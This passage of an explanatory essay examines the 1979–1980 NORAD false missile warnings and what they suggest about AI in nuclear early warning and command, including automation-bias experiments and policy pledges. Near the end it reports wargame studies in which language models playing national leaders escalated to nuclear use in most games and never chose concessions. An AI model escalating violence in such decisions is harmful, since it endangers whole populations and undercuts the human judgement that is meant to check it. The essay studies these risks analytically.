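Backup equipment gives limited protection because it can introduce faults of its own and can fail all at once. The first space shuttle carried four main computers running the same software and a fifth running different software. A correction to an earlier timing fault left a 1 in 67 chance that they would fail to synchronise when the crew switched them on. That failure delayed the launch, and a single computer would not have had it. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, one fire in a cable tray disabled many safety systems meant to back each other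 up. Borning concludes that people should be sceptical of tiny failure probabilities calculated by assuming that failures are independent, as McDonnell Douglas's analysts had done to arrive at "infinitesimal".

Borning also worried about how the Soviet Union might react. On 3 June about 100 B-52 crews had orders to start their engines, and Soviet forces may have seen some of this. If they had raised their own readiness, American sensors might have detected that and prompted a further American alert, much as one mobilisation led to another in 1914. The Pentagon saw no rise in Soviet readiness that night. But when a reporter asked about this danger, Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross answered, "I'm going to duck that question." Borning treats the two arsenals as one system. In calm times it has enough human checks to absorb an error or even several, but in a crisis the two sides react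 more strongly to each other.

Unrelated events that happen together can also look like the start of a war. Borning takes an example from Paul Bracken's history of nuclear command. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American headquarters in Europe received four reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. An American general feared that together the reports might set off NATO's plan for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

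By the 1980s the military wanted computers to combine such reports automatically, a process called data fusion. Borning agreed that there was too much data to merge by hand, but he pointed out that people would have less and less time to check the results. Computers, including the artificial intelligence of the day, lacked common sense and typically gave no sign when a situation was beyond their limits. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a $600 million Pentagon programme, included plans for an AI system that would suggest courses of action in battle. Borning expected it to give useful answers only in situations that the experts who wrote its rules had anticipated. Fusion can also remove the check that worked in 1980, when officers caught the false warnings by comparing NORAD's display with the direct sensor data. They cannot make that comparison if a computer merges everything into one picture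 before they see it.

Launch on warning requires the system to work under exactly these conditions, with only minutes to decide, and Borning argues that no country can responsibly adopt it. He also rejects the reply that a government would switch the policy on only during a crisis, which he says amounts to admitting that the warning system is not fully reliable and then relying on it when caution matters most.

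The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a more careful version, to be used only if American submarines became vulnerable. The United States would launch about 50 Minuteman missiles unarmed on the evidence of several infrared satellites, then arm them in flight by coded command. Garwin calculated that even if a thousand random signals a minute reached the missiles, the risk of one matching the firing code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts the arithmetic but calls it "most misleading", because a random code is only one of many things that could go wrong. The plan also gave up radar confirmation, and the Soviet Union would have seen 50 missiles coming with no way of knowing that they were unarmed.

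Borning's point about testing also counts against riding out an attack, as he acknowledges, because nobody can test whether a command system would survive one. But launching on a false warning is the worse failure because it starts a war, whereas a country whose command system collapses after an attack may fail to retaliate. This favours Borning's position, but it does not address the fear of planners who thought a weak command system would tempt an enemy to strike first. Borning attributed the pressure for launch on warning to reliance on missiles and command posts at known, fixed sites, and he thought the remedy had to be political.

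Some invented numbers can make his claim about crises more exact. If false warnings come at a rate of two a year and every real attack produces a warning, the share of warnings that are real is the attack rate divided by the sum of the attack rate and the false-warning rate.

| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 0.05% | 20% |
| Share that are real after a check that stops 99 of every 100 false warnings | 5% | 96% |

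The computers are equally reliable in both columns. An officer who dismisses every warning is wrong about once in 2,000 warnings in calm times and once in five in the crisis. The crisis rate of 0.5 attacks a year is not especially extreme, since it amounts to about a 1 per cent chance of an attack in any one week.

The last row is more troubling because about one in 26 of the warnings that pass the check during the crisis is still false, and under launch on warning that one could start a nuclear war. Yet an officer who believes such a warning is right 96 per cent of the time, so believing it is reasonable. These figures also leave out Borning's point that crews on high alert may make more mistakes, which would raise the rate of false warnings just as people became readier to believe them.

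### Sagan on what the organisations learned

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is about the organisations that ran the machines. In the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan treats the false warnings as "normal accidents", unforeseen failures that are to be expected in complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another. He thinks the warnings were symptoms of deeper faults in the command system's design. Officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or someone who used the wrong tape, so they learned too little and persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

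Some of the record fits this well. The money for a separate test computer arrived only after the false warnings. The story that someone had loaded the wrong tape spread through Pentagon briefings, although investigators never established that a person was at fault. In June 1980 Brown told Carter that they should be "brutally honest internally" but make their repairs "with a minimum of publicity", an approach that made it hard for outsiders to judge what the military had learned.

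The repairs are evidence that officials saw problems beyond the failed chip. The Pentagon also blamed "faulty message design". NORAD changed the message, added checks and let its officers see what they were sending, while SAC changed the rule that had sent its crews running to their aircraft. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. This would be expected if the repairs worked, though it is hard to say how severely the later failures tested them.

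Sagan is more persuasive about officials' confidence in people. He points out that a false warning could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since the Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands in March 1980 came less than three months before the chip filled SAC's screen with missiles. If the chip had failed during those launches, officers who checked the sensors to disprove the warning would have found real submarine-launched missiles in flight, one of them apparently headed for the United States.

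## The false warnings in arguments about AI in nuclear command

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, counts the November 1979 warning among the nuclear close calls in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about disasters that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Reviewing the book in *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, Chivers (2020) explains that these close calls illustrate how easily people could have done irrecoverable damage. Ord has a separate fear about AI, that very capable systems will follow the letter of their instructions and not the spirit, with lethal results. The NORAD computers had a simpler fault, since they reported missiles that were not in the air.

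Calling the November 1979 false alarm a "close call" overstates how close it came to nuclear war. The declassified record shows that officers dismissed the warning within six minutes and that nobody convened the conference that included the president. The incident is better evidence that false attack data can reach every command post at once.

### A human in the loop

Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve any use of nuclear weapons. In his 2023 reconstruction of the June 1980 false alarms, Podvig argues from them that this guarantees little, because that person depends on information that computers have already processed, with or without AI.

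In June 1980, the officers could see that the satellites and Pave Paws had detected nothing. They still gave weight to a display of random numbers because their checklists told them what to do when missiles appeared on it. No checklist covered what to do if they distrusted the display but didn't know what was wrong with it. On 6 June, SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference call had ended. Podvig blames the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which was behind the procedures and, he thinks, also affected the officers' judgement. He asks readers to imagine a sophisticated AI assessment in place of the numbers. Calling NORAD might not resolve whether the assessment was right if NORAD's own staff did not know how the computer had produced it.

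Brown drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Podvig's about the same false alarms, telling Carter that human safeguards would catch any false alert. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Brown was concerned with actions that could not be undone, and none were taken, while Podvig is concerned with everything people did in response to bad data, including starting bomber engines twice.

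The difference between SAC and NORAD is more useful than either verdict. A needless alert did SAC far less harm than losing its bombers on the ground would have. Its duty officer, who could act on ambiguous data without waiting for a conference, sent crews to their aircraft on both 3 and 6 June. NORAD's officers had to judge whether missiles were coming, and they checked the sensors and judged correctly every time. A human in the loop is a safeguard only if the job includes questioning the machine's warnings and allows time to check them.

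Other writers on AI tend to mention the NORAD incidents in passing. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on the ethics of AI in nuclear decisions, lists the 1979 alarm beside a Soviet one of 1983. Buchanan and Imbrie, in *Hitting the Books*, base their argument on the Soviet alarm, and Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses it as one of three Cold War cases. A Soviet computer reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence, and protocol required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to rely on the computer. Petrov put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent, reported a malfunction, and learned 23 minutes later that he was right.

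The Petrov case supports a different lesson. Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite to give a false reading, and better pattern recognition might have prevented the alarm. At NORAD the sensors were right, and the error arose between them and the screen. A second route for the data helped there, whereas a better detector would have made no difference.

### What a learned system would change

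The errors of June 1980 were easy to spot because the numbers made no sense, the command posts disagreed with each other, and there was separate sensor data to check against. A learned system, which engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules, could remove these clues.

Training on realistic attacks would make such a system tend to display realistic attacks, even when its input was corrupted. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. A fault like the one in June would then look more like November's simulated attack. If the system also merged satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, as Borning feared, officers would have no separate data to check its display against.

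Several displays give little protection against error if one model feeds them all. Suppose two displays are each wrong once in 100 occasions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at the same time once in 10,000. If a tenth of each display's errors come from a shared cause, both are wrong about once in 900, and if all the errors are shared, both are wrong once in 100. Officers who saw two screens agree would then have much less reason for confidence than they supposed. Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, recommends running different AI systems in parallel, with different training data and no system feeding its output to another. That would help, though separately trained systems could still fail on the same unfamiliar event.

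In December 2026, Karim (2026) reported in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* a warning from a disarmament forum in New York that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time to weigh their options. Faster analysis alone should leave more time for checking, because it does not shorten a missile's flight. Leaders lose that time if the military builds its procedures around the faster answer, or if an enemy's weapons become harder to track. Buchanan and Imbrie give the example of hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly too low for ground-based sensors to follow well and can change course.

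The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* estimates that officers today have only a few minutes to assess a warning and that the president would then have perhaps ten. The article treats the 1980 failure as a reason to take missiles off high alert, a remedy that would work whatever caused the false warning, but it does not discuss AI.

### The case for more software

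Software could have caught both faults sooner than people did. In November 1979, people took about a minute to notice that the display contradicted the satellite data, and a program comparing the two could have flagged this almost at once. In June 1980, a program could have compared each outgoing message with the data behind it, as NORAD's programs did after the repairs. Neither check needs AI, because engineers can write both as simple rules that other engineers can inspect.

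The case for AI is stronger where nobody can write a good rule, such as for telling a missile from sunlight on a cloud or a falling rocket body. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, provided governments understand its risks better. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, considers an algorithm that could support restraint by providing compelling evidence that an alert was false.

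An adviser that can only recommend waiting could still make officers more confident that a warning is real, because they would also draw conclusions when it recommends nothing. Suppose that in a crisis one warning in five is real, and that the adviser recommends waiting for nine out of ten false warnings and never for a real one. When it makes no recommendation, the chance that the warning is real rises from 20 to 71 per cent. That inference is sound only if the adviser works. If the fault that produced the false warning has also disabled the adviser, officers will take the lack of a recommendation as confirmation.

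Lin (2025) argues more modestly in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that AI can improve efficiency in areas such as predictive maintenance and operational planning, but that some of its risks are inherent in machine learning and people must keep meaningful control of nuclear decisions. People have more time to find an error in a maintenance forecast than an error in a missile warning.

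### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency of people to trust a machine's output over other evidence. It was a factor when American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The crews had the final decision, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and they rejected the identification.

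An experiment Tao ran for an undergraduate thesis comes closest to the NORAD situation. Tao gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. Two groups also saw what they believed was an AI system's assessment of the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look very alarming, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

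| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI advice that had been reliable | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI advice that had failed badly once | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

Only these head counts fit both the percentages and the total of 113. They are small, and 68 per cent of the participants reported no relevant expertise. Tao also had no group given the same advice by a human analyst, so some participants may have been deferring to advice in general rather than to a machine.

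In the most hopeful result, a single earlier failure removed the effect. Tao suggests showing operators such failures in training. This may have limits, because SAC staff saw the display fail on 3 June 1980 and still sent crews to start their engines on 6 June. An officer who doubts the display may still act on it if ignoring a real attack would be far worse than a needless alert.

Experiments with military participants have found less automation bias. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then offered advice from an AI system or a human analyst and let the cadets change their answers. In the easier trials, where the cadets could check the aircraft by eye, they switched to follow wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with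 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When only trials with wrong AI advice are counted, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

Both groups also kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, perhaps because they were confident rather than because they distrusted the AI. The comparison is imperfect because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. It also leaves out a kind of automation bias that matters for early warning, in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm.

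A larger experiment used a replica of a real AI targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

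When participants received more detailed information, the gap between human and AI sources disappeared. That helps if the AI is right, but a detailed and convincing explanation might also win trust for a false missile warning. The choice also differs from the one in a missile warning, because an officer who doubts a target can usually wait, but during a warning the officer may think the country will lose its missiles by waiting.

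These results can be partly reconciled. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and stronger when online workers judged matters in which they had no stake. Warning officers are experts, so Tao's figure is probably too high for them. A president, who would make the launch decision with little practice, may more closely resemble Tao's participants.

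### Language models in simulated crises

Other experiments have tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as the decision-makers. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 and 86 per cent of its games, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

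The games included accidents and deadlines, both of which bear on false warnings. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a choice that was already extreme. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot completely separate the two effects, but the change is large enough to worry anyone who wants such a model's advice on a decision that must be made in ten minutes.

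In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates with a different method. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and wording, and asked every question five times, which produced 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, and nearly all of these were threats. Part of the difference from Payne's result arises because Payne counted games in which a choice occurred at least once, rather than individual responses. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model that made a given choice on one turn in ten would make it at least once in 81 per cent of games that long.

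The most relevant finding by Jensen and colleagues is that all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. In June 1980, disagreement between screens warned officers that something was wrong. A leader who asks a model once gets one confident answer and no such warning, so staff would have to repeat the question and show the leader how much the answers vary. Newer models have replaced most of those in both experiments and may behave differently. Both experiments also concern what to do in a crisis, whereas NORAD's computers failed at the earlier stage of establishing whether there was an attack.

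### What current policy covers

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of nuclear command: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The NORAD failures were in situation monitoring, which includes collecting and assessing information about possible threats. Most official promises about AI, however, concern the decision to use nuclear weapons.

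The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for the use of nuclear weapons (CNAS, 2024). In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes the problem they addressed as leaders letting a machine judge whether or how to start a nuclear war. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some promise of this kind.

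All of these promises would have been kept in November 1979 and June 1980, because people controlled the launch decision throughout. But they would not have stopped the false missiles from appearing on the screens or the crews from starting their engines. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues, human control of the final decision may not be enough if the people in control have come to rely on the AI. The promises still have value because they rule out the most direct way for a computer error to start a war.

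The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more relevant to the NORAD problem. It urges states to train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Its guidance could apply to warning officers as well as to people choosing targets, but the declaration leaves the design of warning systems to each country.

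The broadest recent appeal came on 4 December 2026 from the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that they called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of building AI into command and control systems, which would include warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

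Some supporters of AI in the American military want to use it in the parts of nuclear command that the promises do not cover. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate. Tao instead proposes a temporary ban that would keep language models and other systems that no one can explain out of nuclear decision support, including high-level early warning. A narrower rule, drawing on the repairs of 1980, would have command posts keep a direct sensor feed that no AI has processed and have officers consult it before any forces go on alert.
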